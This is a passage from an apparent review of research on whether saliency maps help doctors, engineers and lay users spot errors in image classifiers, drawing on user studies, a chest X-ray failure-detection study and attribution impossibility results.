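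Maps may also have distracted people from patterns in the answers. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a model's answer. Blurring made no difference when the model had found no bus or train. Five of the six people without maps described this pattern, but only three of the 24 with real maps did. One person with Grad-CAM maps thought the model looked for streaks of similar colour. People who saw maps with every question mostly described reading each map, while those who saw maps only with the examples more often compared the new photograph with similar ones.

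### How developers use maps

Developers who value maps often use them to decide what to investigate next. In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five engineers who work with heatmaps. All had found cases where a model focused on an unreasonable part of the image. One used maps to compare models that performed differently for no obvious reason. Another said that if a mistake looked unreasonable, he would explore his data to find out why the model was not robust.

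The researchers recruited people who already used heatmaps, so we can't estimate from the interviews how often maps lead engineers to real faults. But a map can be less reliable for this use than for deciding whether to release a model, because an engineer who follows a false alarm only loses some time. She can test the hypothesis by changing the image, for example by putting snow behind huskies and counting how many the model then labels as wolves. Like the spurious score, this test directly measures how much the model relies on the cue.

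The engineers also found the work exhausting because they had to search through maps without a systematic method. Sun and colleagues therefore built a tool that finds photographs in which the model's attention overlaps with irrelevant objects. Engineers can then mark where the model's attention should be, and the tool uses those marks to retrain the model. Twelve engineers used it over two days to improve a gender classifier, and all of them produced a more accurate model than existing techniques did. Some of the improvement came from the retraining, so the result does not show how well the engineers would have judged the original model from its maps.

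Software can also combine maps from many images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the importance of labelled parts, such as "person", "rock" or "water", across photographs of different activities, so users do not have to compare picture and caption by eye as the workers did. The totals showed that one network depended heavily on the surroundings, and that a network trained on less biased photographs gave more importance to the person. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps with similar spatial patterns so that people can inspect them for unknown cues that vary between images.

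The user still has to decide whether a pattern is a fault. Water is reasonable evidence that a person is diving, but a network that relies on it too heavily may also classify a photograph of someone fishing as diving. To decide, the user needs to know where the model will be used and what photographs it will be given.

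## Whether a map can show that a prediction is wrong

A developer looks at saliency maps to learn whether a model relies on snow or a hospital tag. A doctor usually has the narrower question of whether the prediction in front of her is wrong. She cannot answer it from the map if maps of wrong predictions look just like maps of right ones. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps differ, using a very large number of predictions and no users.

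Two models, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another, were trained on chest X-rays from an American research hospital, the NIH Clinical Center. Both then classified new X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi, marking up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, as present or absent. This gave 303,768 decisions per model. When a model reported a finding, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the model and the site, so there were many errors that a map could expose.

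### One number per map

Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to a single score:

map score = (share of the map's intensity inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

If the chest region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the map's intensity, the score is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1, and a map entirely outside the chest scores 0. The score divides by the chest's share of the image because hospitals frame the chest differently, which would change the share of intensity inside it even if the model behaved the same way.

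A useful warning signal would give correct reports higher scores than false alarms. Researchers call this failure detection and measure it by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct report scores higher than a randomly chosen false alarm, with ties counting as half. If two correct reports score 1.8 and 1.5 and two false alarms score 1.6 and 1.4, the correct report scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the area is 0.75. A score no better than chance gives 0.5.

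The obvious rival to the map is the model's own confidence, here the distance between its output and the threshold for reporting a finding.

| Model and site | Confidence alone | Map score alone | Change from adding the map score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
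| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The last column compares two error detectors fitted on NIH patients. Both use the model's confidence and how much its answer changes when the X-ray is mirrored, and one also uses the map score. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site, so adding the map score would put at most 11 more pairs in 1,000 in the right order.

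The network's confidence helps modestly in identifying false alarms. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reports were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest map scores lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by map score raised the share of false alarms slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

### A link that changed between hospitals

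For the convolutional network, adding the map score made the detector clearly worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, among reports with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat a concentrated map as a sign of error. In Hanoi, reports with such maps were more often correct. Chapagai and colleagues call this a reversal, which is a strong word because the map score was barely distinguishable from chance at the NIH, but two other methods of making maps shifted in the same direction. Refitting the detector on labelled cases from Hanoi corrected the direction, but the map score still gave no significant improvement.

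Much of the change probably came from the mix of findings. For example, suppose that maps for an enlarged heart always score 1.9 and maps for hazy patches in the lung always score 1.4, whether the report is right or wrong. Two hospitals each have 100 reports of each kind. At the first, 30 of the heart reports and 60 of the haze reports are right. At the second, 60 of the heart reports and 30 of the haze reports are right. The area for the map score is then 0.35 at the first hospital and 0.65 at the second, even though the score can't help distinguish right from wrong reports of the same finding.

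The real data look similar. When the researchers analysed each finding separately, the typical area for the convolutional network was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. These figures are also closer to a doctor's situation, because she already knows which finding the model reported. Label errors may have contributed too. Software extracted the NIH labels from written radiology reports, so some of the "false alarms" there were probably real findings that the labels missed.

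The map score did contain information about findings the model missed. When the convolutional network missed a finding, its map for that finding was usually more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was absent. In these cases, the evidence was strong but fell short of the threshold. The model's confidence already provided most of this information, and the map score added a useful amount (0.024 to 0.052) only after the researchers refitted the detector with local labels. A doctor could benefit only if the software also drew maps for findings the model had ruled out.

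### Why the map repeats the score

For many convolutional networks, a short derivation explains part of the result. The last layer of feature maps contains a value Aₖ(u, v) for each feature map k and each position (u, v). The network averages each feature map over all positions, multiplies the average by a weight wₖ, and adds everything up with a constant b, called the bias:

score = b + Σₖ wₖ × (average of Aₖ over positions)

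The order of adding and averaging makes no difference, so this is the same as

score = b + average over positions of (Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v))

The expression in brackets gives one number per position, and these numbers form the class activation map, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016. The map is therefore the class score, minus the bias, spread over the image.

A hypothetical network with two 2-by-2 feature maps and a bias of 0.5 illustrates the two ways to get the same score.

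| Cell | Feature map 1 (weight 2) | Feature map 2 (weight −1) | Class activation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

Averaging first gives 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2.5, and averaging the class activation map gives the same result, 0.5 + 2 = 2.5.

In such a network, Grad-CAM produces the same map with the negative cells set to zero and the rest divided by the number of cells. Here that leaves 2 in the top left and 1 in the bottom left, and removes the evidence against the class. If the software scales the colours so that the brightest cell is full red, the picture also no longer shows the total amount of evidence. An image with activations a tenth as large would score only 0.7 but produce the same picture.

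The remaining information in the map is position. Moving the 8 from the top left to the bottom right, and the −2 the other way, changes the map but not the score. Position could expose an error if false alarms came from places where disease cannot occur, such as the bones that the biased pneumonia model relied on. But a shadow that a model mistakes for a tumour lies in the lung, as a tumour does. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's reports had a map score below 1, whether they were right or wrong.

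The derivation doesn't make the map score redundant, since the score depends on where the evidence lies, not how much there is. The derivation also doesn't apply to the transformer, which has no such averaging step. Grad-CAM worked poorly on the transformer and often spread its values almost evenly over the image. But the map score was no better with LIME or with SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The score's area with both methods stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 at every site.

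### What a radiologist might see in the same map

Chapagai and colleagues tested only one numerical summary of the maps and no human readers. The summary is crude because the chest region contains nearly everything that radiologists outlined, so a map for fluid around the lungs gets the same score whether it marks the fluid or the heart. The researchers note that other statistics might work better, such as how much different methods disagree about the same prediction.

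More importantly, the score uses the map and the outline of the chest but not what the X-ray shows at the marked spot. A radiologist can look there and recognize a nipple shadow or a fold of skin. The factory workers who inspected circuit boards probably caught false alarms this way. A map can therefore help someone find an error even if it couldn't be detected with any number computed from the map alone.

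Readers may also get less information from a map than its score captures. They cannot tell by eye whether a map scores 1.5 or 1.6, and the clinicians who saw bones marked in red on X-rays mostly kept following the model. The study casts doubt on whether doctors can catch errors by checking that the red area is on the chest, but it leaves open whether they can catch them by checking what the red area covers.

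### Whether maps depend on the model at all

Earlier tests without users had a weaker requirement. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) required that a map change when the model does. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, beginning at the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the maps before and after. Randomization destroys what a network has learned, so a map that stays the same afterwards cannot explain what the network learned.

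Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when layers were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps however many layers were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation to get finer detail. The maps from both guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model.

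In integrated gradients maps, randomizing the model's top layers scrambled which pixels had positive and which had negative values, but the outline of a bird in the photograph stayed visible. One reason is that the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map partly reproduces the photograph. When the signs were ignored, the maps ranked the pixels similarly before and after randomization. The maps in Chu and colleagues' age trial also did not distinguish positive from negative values.

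In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. But its integrated-gradients maps for handwritten digits still followed the strokes of the digit, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents passing the weight randomization test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When each image combined several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

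Passing a randomization test is weak evidence in favour of a saliency map. Chapagai and colleagues randomized the last layer of both their models and found almost no correlation between the Grad-CAM maps from before and after. The maps clearly depended on what the models had learned, but they did not help to identify wrong reports.

### Whether maps mark the disease

A radiologist is more likely to judge a map by whether it marks the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group outlined it again and marked its most representative point. A map scored a hit if its brightest pixel fell inside the reference outline.

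Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 65.9%, and generally wider for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Saporta and colleagues also measured overlap, the area both outlines share divided by the total area they cover. By that measure, Grad-CAM was worse than the radiologists on average but better on two findings, both of which affect the density of lung tissue.

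Chapagai and colleagues found similar results. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline in 57.5% of cases for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. For all annotated findings in Hanoi, the convolutional network's rate was 32.7%.

A model can predict accurately even when its maps have a low hit rate. In the comparison by Saporta and colleagues, the model recognized support devices such as pacemakers very accurately (area under the curve of 0.969), but the map's brightest pixel hit the device only 35.7% of the time. The model may have relied on something that tends to accompany a device, or the map may have misrepresented a model that relied on the device itself. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know which is at fault. In either case, a doctor who rejected predictions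 because of misplaced maps would have discounted a very accurate model.

Hit rates also cannot be computed for false alarms, because a disease that isn't there has no correct location. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps were better placed when the model was more confident, so a well-placed map in their comparison was partly a sign of high confidence, which a user could read directly from the confidence score. Not every model shows this pattern. In the Stanford data that Chapagai and colleagues used, the convolutional network's maps hit the findings it had reported more often than annotated findings in general (68.7% against 54.1%), while the transformer's maps hit them less often (15.1% against 36.8%).

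Some comparisons have been more favorable to maps. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) recorded where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. By one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. But radiologists also look carefully at places that turn out to be healthy, so a map can resemble their gaze even when the prediction is a false alarm. Developers have since used the outlines collected by Saporta and colleagues to test new designs, including *MedicalPatchNet*, a classifier that produces its own map by judging an image patch by patch.

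### What an attribution cannot determine

A doctor might also use a map to judge whether the model would still report a tumour if part of the image were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients and SHAP can be no better than guessing for such questions.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions, one per feature, each feature must receive the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

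The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. A black baseline image meets the baseline condition for any pixel that is not nearly black. Second, for every model in the family of possible models, the family must also contain models that match it inside the range and continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this, but a family of purely linear models is not.

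Suppose a user wants to decide from the attribution whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Let sensitivity and specificity be her success rates on the two kinds of model, in each case for the model on which she does worst. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so she cannot be sure of doing better than that.

A one-feature example shows why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model F is f(x) = x. Model G is g(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5 and 3 − 2x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness both attributions are 1. A small increase in x from 1 raises the output of F but lowers the output of G. No rule that uses only the attribution can distinguish the two models. The plain gradient at the input is 1 for F and −2 for G, so it can distinguish them.

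This is a worst-case result, and models like G might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a family of very simple curves. They proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong for at least a quarter of them. They also trained networks on three standard sets of small images and tried to predict the effect of changing single pixels. All the methods they tested, including gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, performed close to guessing. But a doctor would ask about much larger areas than one pixel. And on tabular data with about ten features, the simpler methods sometimes did much better than guessing.

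The theorem limits what a user can infer about the model's behaviour. Inferring that behaviour is only one step towards finding an error, and the theorem does not cover whether a prediction is correct. It also does not apply to Grad-CAM, which is not complete because it drops negative values.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to change the input and run the model again. If the output can change by at most one unit per unit of input, they show that n random trials detect a model that is sensitive to one feature with probability of at least

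1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ

where δ is the size of the change to the feature and ε is the change in output that matters. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for 92%. The cost grows quickly with the number of features, however, and ten pixels together need about 20,000 trials. A doctor who moves a slider in a concept bottleneck model is running a small experiment of the same kind, with named features in place of pixels. Probing therefore gives her information that a map may not contain.

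Later work has extended these limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, equally accurate models can rely on either one, so a faithful ranking must change from model to model.

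### Maps for named features

In a concept bottleneck model, like the one Furby and colleagues gave to dermatologists, a map can also explain the model's prediction of a single feature, such as "plaque". The map helps a doctor spot a false "plaque" prediction only if maps for correct "plaque" predictions normally mark the plaque.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the saliency map for a feature of a bird often does not mark that feature, even in photographs where the model predicted it correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg with all three methods they tried. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that the bird's eye was often important to predictions of features unrelated to eyes. Margeloiu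 and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may be badly suited to concept bottleneck models, so the mismatch may come from the maps as well as the models.

They also found that a feature's value can contain more information than its name suggests. For knee X-rays, they trained models that had to predict the arthritis grade from a single feature. When a model learned the feature and the grade together, its typical error was 0.44 to 0.50 grades, depending on the feature. Predicting the grade from the feature's true value gave a larger error, 0.59 to 0.80 grades. The model's value for a feature such as "bone spurs" must therefore have contained other information about the grade. A doctor who corrects that value also removes the extra information, which is one possible reason why corrections do not always improve a model's answer.

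Furby and colleagues traced misplaced maps to the training data in their earlier study of playing cards. Each image showed three cards, and the model had to name them. When the cards appeared in many different combinations, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance usually fell on the right card. When certain cards always appeared together, such as the two, three and four of hearts, most maps also spread relevance over the wrong cards. Any one of those three cards was enough to predict all three, so the model could name them correctly without learning which symbols belonged to which name.

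Medical features often occur together too. On chest X-rays, less than 40% of the maps' positive relevance fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined, even for the feature whose map matched best. In a version of the data where the same features always occurred together, the maps for different features marked nearly the same places. The maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's weights, so part of the pattern may reflect the images more than the model.

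The playing-card models with the misplaced maps identified 99.99% of the cards correctly. A map that highlighted the wrong card therefore almost never meant that the predicted value was wrong, and a user who corrected the model whenever its map looked wrong would nearly always have introduced an error.

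## What the experiments have in common and where they differ

Overruling a model whenever its map looks wrong would have made the playing-card models' answers much worse, but it would have protected patients from the biased pneumonia model. Müller reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications to find out when maps are useful. All the studies measured how people performed with maps of images, not just how they rated the maps.

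### Counting benefits, costs and null effects

In 47 of the 68 studies, Müller could compare maps with a baseline without them. Maps had some benefit in 26 of these studies (55.3%), some cost in 14 (29.8%) and no effect in 33 (70.2%). These groups overlap because one study can have several outcomes. The eye study by Sayres and colleagues, for example, counts three times, as a benefit for diseased eyes, a cost for healthy ones and no effect overall.

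These counts don't measure the size of an effect. A gain of one point in one condition counts as much as a gain of 20 points in every condition, and Müller warns against reading much into the percentages. Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis, so some of the benefits and harms may be due to chance. The comparisons also differ in difficulty. Müller's table lists a benefit for all four HIVE experiments, but they had no baseline without maps, and the benefit was that people did better than they would have by guessing.

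### The size of the average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, estimated the size of the effect by pooling 33 studies in which people classified something, sometimes with a model's help. The studies used many kinds of explanations, for text and tables as well as images. Haag left out studies in which people had to predict the model's answer.

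Adding an explanation to a prediction improved people's accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16), or 0.9 percentage points if the standard deviation between people is 10 points. This may be an overestimate, because the gain was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, and not significant, in those with a low risk. A prediction and explanation together improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction.

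An effect this small would produce null results in nearly every study. If maps raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations and every study compared two groups of 30 people, only about 6% of the studies would find a significant difference, and about one in six of those differences would be in the wrong direction. A study would need around 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

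Haag's data give limited support to the idea that an average near zero hides large benefits in some tasks and large harms in others. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, the average hardly moved (0.10), and most of the variation beyond chance disappeared. The remaining results look much like a single small effect measured with a lot of noise.

Two broader meta-analyses reached different results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) covered 106 experiments and found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. The same team's newer, largely automated analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory.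 It comes from comparing different experiments, so the ones with explanations may have had better models or easier tasks.

### When the model is right and when it is wrong

Müller's main finding is that the effect of saliency maps depends on the task. In tasks about the model, such as predicting its answer, maps help mostly when the model is wrong. In tasks about the image, such as diagnosing an X-ray, they help only when the model is right. She considers this plausible because a map should alert people to a fault in the first kind of task and direct them to useful evidence in the second.

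The table compares the main experiments. "Instead of" refers to the baseline without maps, and a dash means a measure does not apply or has no comparable figure.

| Task and study | Users | Corrections with maps | Weight given to predictions | Accuracy with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose a skin lesion (Furby and colleagues) | Doctors | 11 slider moves instead of 82 | Agreement of 78% instead of 77% | 81.7% instead of 75%, not significant |
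| Guess an age (Chu and colleagues) | Lay people | — | Guesses 0.4 years closer to the model's, not significant | Error 0.4 years smaller, not significant |
| Accept or reject an everyday label (Nguyen and colleagues) | Lay people | 59% of wrong labels rejected instead of 61% | — | 72.6% instead of 72.4% |
| Accept or reject a dog breed (Nguyen and colleagues) | Lay people | 39% of wrong labels rejected instead of 42% | — | 60.6% instead of 61.7% |
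| Judge a mole (Xu and colleagues) | Lay people | — | Slightly more influence, right or wrong | No detectable change |
| Inspect a circuit board (Senoner and colleagues) | Factory workers | 7.6 per person instead of 17.0 | More for right predictions, less for wrong ones | Balanced accuracy of 96.3% instead of 88.6% |
| Find a lung lesion (Senoner and colleagues) | Radiologists | 10.6 per person instead of 15.3 | More for right predictions, perhaps also for wrong ones | Balanced accuracy of 83.8% instead of 79.1% |
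| Diagnose respiratory failure (Jabbour and colleagues) | Hospital clinicians | — | Biased model still followed | 1.5 points higher with a sound model, 2.2 with a biased one (the latter not significant) |
| Predict a model's label (Yang and colleagues) | Lay people | — | Prediction hidden; people expected more mistakes | About 10 points higher for wrong answers, 8 lower for right ones |
| Predict whether a network detects an animal (Alqaraawi and colleagues) | People with a technical background | — | Prediction hidden | 60.7% instead of 55.1%, mostly from the network's errors |
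| Guess which mistake a model made (Shen and Huang) | Online workers | — | Prediction hidden | 63% instead of 73% in the second experiment |

The radiologists fit Müller's pattern for tasks about the image, since their whole gain came from following correct predictions more often. The factory workers also overruled more wrong predictions, which does not fit the pattern. Müller's review contains no comparable study of people searching for a defect. She excluded three publications on target detection because they could not separate the map's effect from the model's. But she expected maps to help in such tasks, because visual cues work well in other inspection tasks.

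Of the experiments with tasks about the model, the two that asked people to predict a label or a detection fit the pattern. Shen and Huang's does not, because the maps made people worse at the task even though the model was always wrong. Müller attributes such failures to the kind of mistake the model makes, since maps help little when it has confused two things that look alike.

Little evidence supports the image half of the pattern. Müller cites the eye study and four publications on learning. In two of these, people had to predict the model's answer, which her own table classes as a task about the model. In the other two, maps served as feedback while people learned to tell categories apart. The eye study is therefore her only direct evidence that maps help people who are shown a correct prediction.

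The pattern could also arise without maps helping people tell right predictions from wrong ones. If a map makes people accept five more labels in every hundred, whether or not the labels are correct, their accuracy rises five points when the model is right and falls five points when it is wrong. If a map makes people expect more mistakes everywhere, as Yang and colleagues' maps seem to have done, the effects are reversed. Only two experiments in the table, the one with circuit boards and the one by Alqaraawi and colleagues, show a clear gain on the model's errors without a loss elsewhere. In both, people needed to find something with a definite place in the picture, such as a missing component or the legs of a horse.

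### Whether users can check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer. In their main example, an AI draws a path to show that a maze has a way out. Finding a path may take a long search, but following the drawn one takes little effort, so a person can accept a good path and reject a bad one without solving the maze. If the drawn path runs through a wall, though, the person still can't conclude that the maze has no way out, because another path may exist.

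Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which does not establish that the answer is right. Fok and Weld point out that a model can be wrong for a plausible reason, for example when it calls a film review positive and highlights real praise, but the review ends in disappointment. They add that a model can also be right for a bad reason, and the user may then reject a correct answer. Even a user who realizes that a bad reason doesn't make the answer wrong has to solve the problem from scratch.

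Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that people could verify the answer, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, predictions with confidence scores achieved the same without explanations. Fok and Weld already knew the outcomes when they decided which explanations allow verification, which may have made the split cleaner. Only two of the 29 results concern saliency maps of images.

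The circuit-board experiment supports the argument best, since workers could check the marked spot themselves and made fewer errors than the model alone. The experiments on age and dog breed also support it, because a red patch on a wrinkle or a snout doesn't show whether the answer is right, and the maps hardly changed accuracy. The radiology result is harder to explain, because radiologists could also inspect the marked spot, yet those with maps overruled no more of the model's mistakes than those without.

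Fok and Weld also consider the problem of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. They expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, but that drawing the path to only one would not, because another exit could be nearer. A saliency map for a single label is like the path to one exit. HIVE showed people maps for four candidate classes, which is closer to drawing all the paths, except that the maps had no lengths to compare. When the model was wrong, people with Grad-CAM did barely better than guessing.

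Being able to verify an AI's answers does not guarantee a large gain in accuracy either. In an example by Fok and Weld, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 10% of the time, and she can check its answers perfectly. She accepts the correct ones and solves the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to only 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

### Where without what

Colin and colleagues attribute the problem to the map itself, which shows which parts of an image the model used but not which features it used there. This fits their results, in which maps helped greatly with huskies and wolves but not with the two species of fox.

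Their third pair of classes was two families of leaves. Lay people cannot easily tell these leaves apart, but they differ in places that a map can mark, such as the veins or the edge. After five training examples, people who had seen plain gradient maps predicted 83.2% of the network's answers, compared with 70.1% for those without maps. By the third test, people without maps had narrowed the gap, with 78.6% against 82.4%. Maps can thus help with classes that look alike to a novice, provided that people can see the difference once they look in the right place.

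More faithful maps would not necessarily solve the problem. Colin and colleagues scored each method's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how far the network's output fell. These scores did not predict which maps helped people. If anything, the more faithful methods tended to be less useful.

This explanation fits the dog-breed and mole tasks well, since everyone already knows where the dog or the mole is. But people also fail when location is all the information they need. The biased pneumonia model's maps marked the wrong part of the X-ray, yet most of the harm remained, and online workers could not tell from maps whether a network relied on a picture or its caption. Knowing the location helps only if people also work out what it implies about the prediction.

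Map quality can matter when the image is poor. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) studied photographs with blur or altered colours. On a blurred photograph of a man with a fish, an ordinary network's Grad-CAM map for "fish" marked the man. The researchers trained a network to produce maps of blurred photographs that resemble an ordinary network's maps of the sharp originals, and these maps improved people's performance. In Chu and colleagues' age trial, by contrast, even random maps did little damage. This difference makes sense, because anyone can find the eyes in a clear portrait without a map but may need one to find the fish in a blurred photograph.

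### Maps as a sign of competence

A third explanation is that people take the presence of a map as a sign that the model is reliable, and stop checking. The most striking evidence comes from the doctors who saw maps and corrected no errors. Lay people also accepted more wrong dog-breed predictions when shown extremal perturbation maps than when shown the confidence score alone.

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of medical decision aids, most of them with fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally raised the clinicians' trust and their confidence in the diagnosis. They also often increased mental effort, which suggests that the clinicians had not stopped thinking. Müller also found studies in which maps slowed people down. For example, experts searching sonar images for mines took longer with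 maps and were no more accurate, though they may have spent the extra time studying the map instead of checking the answer.

The idea that any map reassures people is supported less by their behaviour than by their attitudes. With random maps, people's age guesses were slightly further from the model's predictions, whereas reassurance should have brought them closer. The doctors who saw maps agreed with the model no more often than those who didn't. Factory workers made fewer corrections with maps but caught more of the model's mistakes, so fewer corrections don't show that people have stopped checking. People who had to predict a model's output expected more mistakes after seeing maps, perhaps because they saw no label that the map could seem to confirm.

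Reassurance may still explain the missing feature corrections and some of the wrongly accepted dog breeds, but it does not explain the effects of saliency maps in general. The largest gain in accuracy is explained by users being able to check the spot the map marked. Most of the null results are explained by the fact that a map shows which part of an image influenced the prediction, but not what about that part mattered.

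### What has worked better than a map

Müller found 25 studies that compared saliency maps with extended maps or other kinds of explanation. The saliency maps did worse in 76% of them. Many of these studies came from researchers presenting a new method, and Müller points out that they often designed the comparison to show the method's advantages.

A confidence score gives the user direct evidence about whether the prediction is likely to be wrong, which a map usually does not. In the eye study, the scores accounted for most of the improvement. On chest X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues found that the model's confidence identified false alarms modestly well and the map score hardly at all. Few user studies compare the two directly, though. Most add a map to a score, and Müller found that this sometimes improved performance, often made no difference and in one case reduced it. Scores themselves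 had no significant effect across the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis.

Similar examples did better than maps in most of the comparisons that Müller lists, but in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments they did better than Grad-CAM only on everyday photographs and worse on dog breeds. Yang and colleagues found that maps helped more when the model misclassified something familiar, while examples helped more when it correctly classified something unfamiliar.

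Haag found no such advantage for examples. Compared with a prediction alone, examples improved accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations, while explanations that score the input's features, including saliency maps, improved it by 0.11. The difference was not significant, and the interval for examples is wide (−0.14 to 0.27). Haag compared results from different experiments, whereas Müller relied on experiments that tested both kinds of explanation on the same task. Direct comparisons deserve more weight here, but they don't establish how far the advantage extends beyond the tasks that researchers chose.

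Saliency maps show where a model looked but not what it saw there, and the most natural response is to combine them with concepts. Some methods show image patches from the training data that the network treats as similar to the marked region, and others attach scores to named concepts. In Müller's table, the combination did best in two 2023 experiments by Fel and colleagues, one on detecting a bias and one on telling similar classes apart. In their third experiment, people had to understand why a model confused two classes, and neither ordinary maps nor the combination helped. Müller nevertheless writes that the combination was more helpful than ordinary maps in every study.

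That failure matters for Colin and colleagues' argument, because if the missing "what" were the only reason people could not understand the confusion, adding it should have helped. Perhaps the patches did not convey the right feature, or the model confused the classes for reasons that no picture of its evidence makes clear. Concept explanations may also fail because people don't pay attention to them. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, a concept test led people to reject a faulty model only after a warning about spurious cues.

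Feedback may be another way to make explanations useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis. Among those with explanations, people and AI together did better relative to the stronger of the two working alone if participants learned the right answer after each case (a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, with an interval from 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, there was no clear link. Feedback could teach people what a suspicious map looks like, but this evidence comes from a comparison between experiments. In a randomized test by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, feedback made people much better at predicting a model, but saliency maps gave no further improvement. Feedback might still help people who have to decide whether to accept a diagnosis, which is a different task from predicting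 the model.

### Highlighted words

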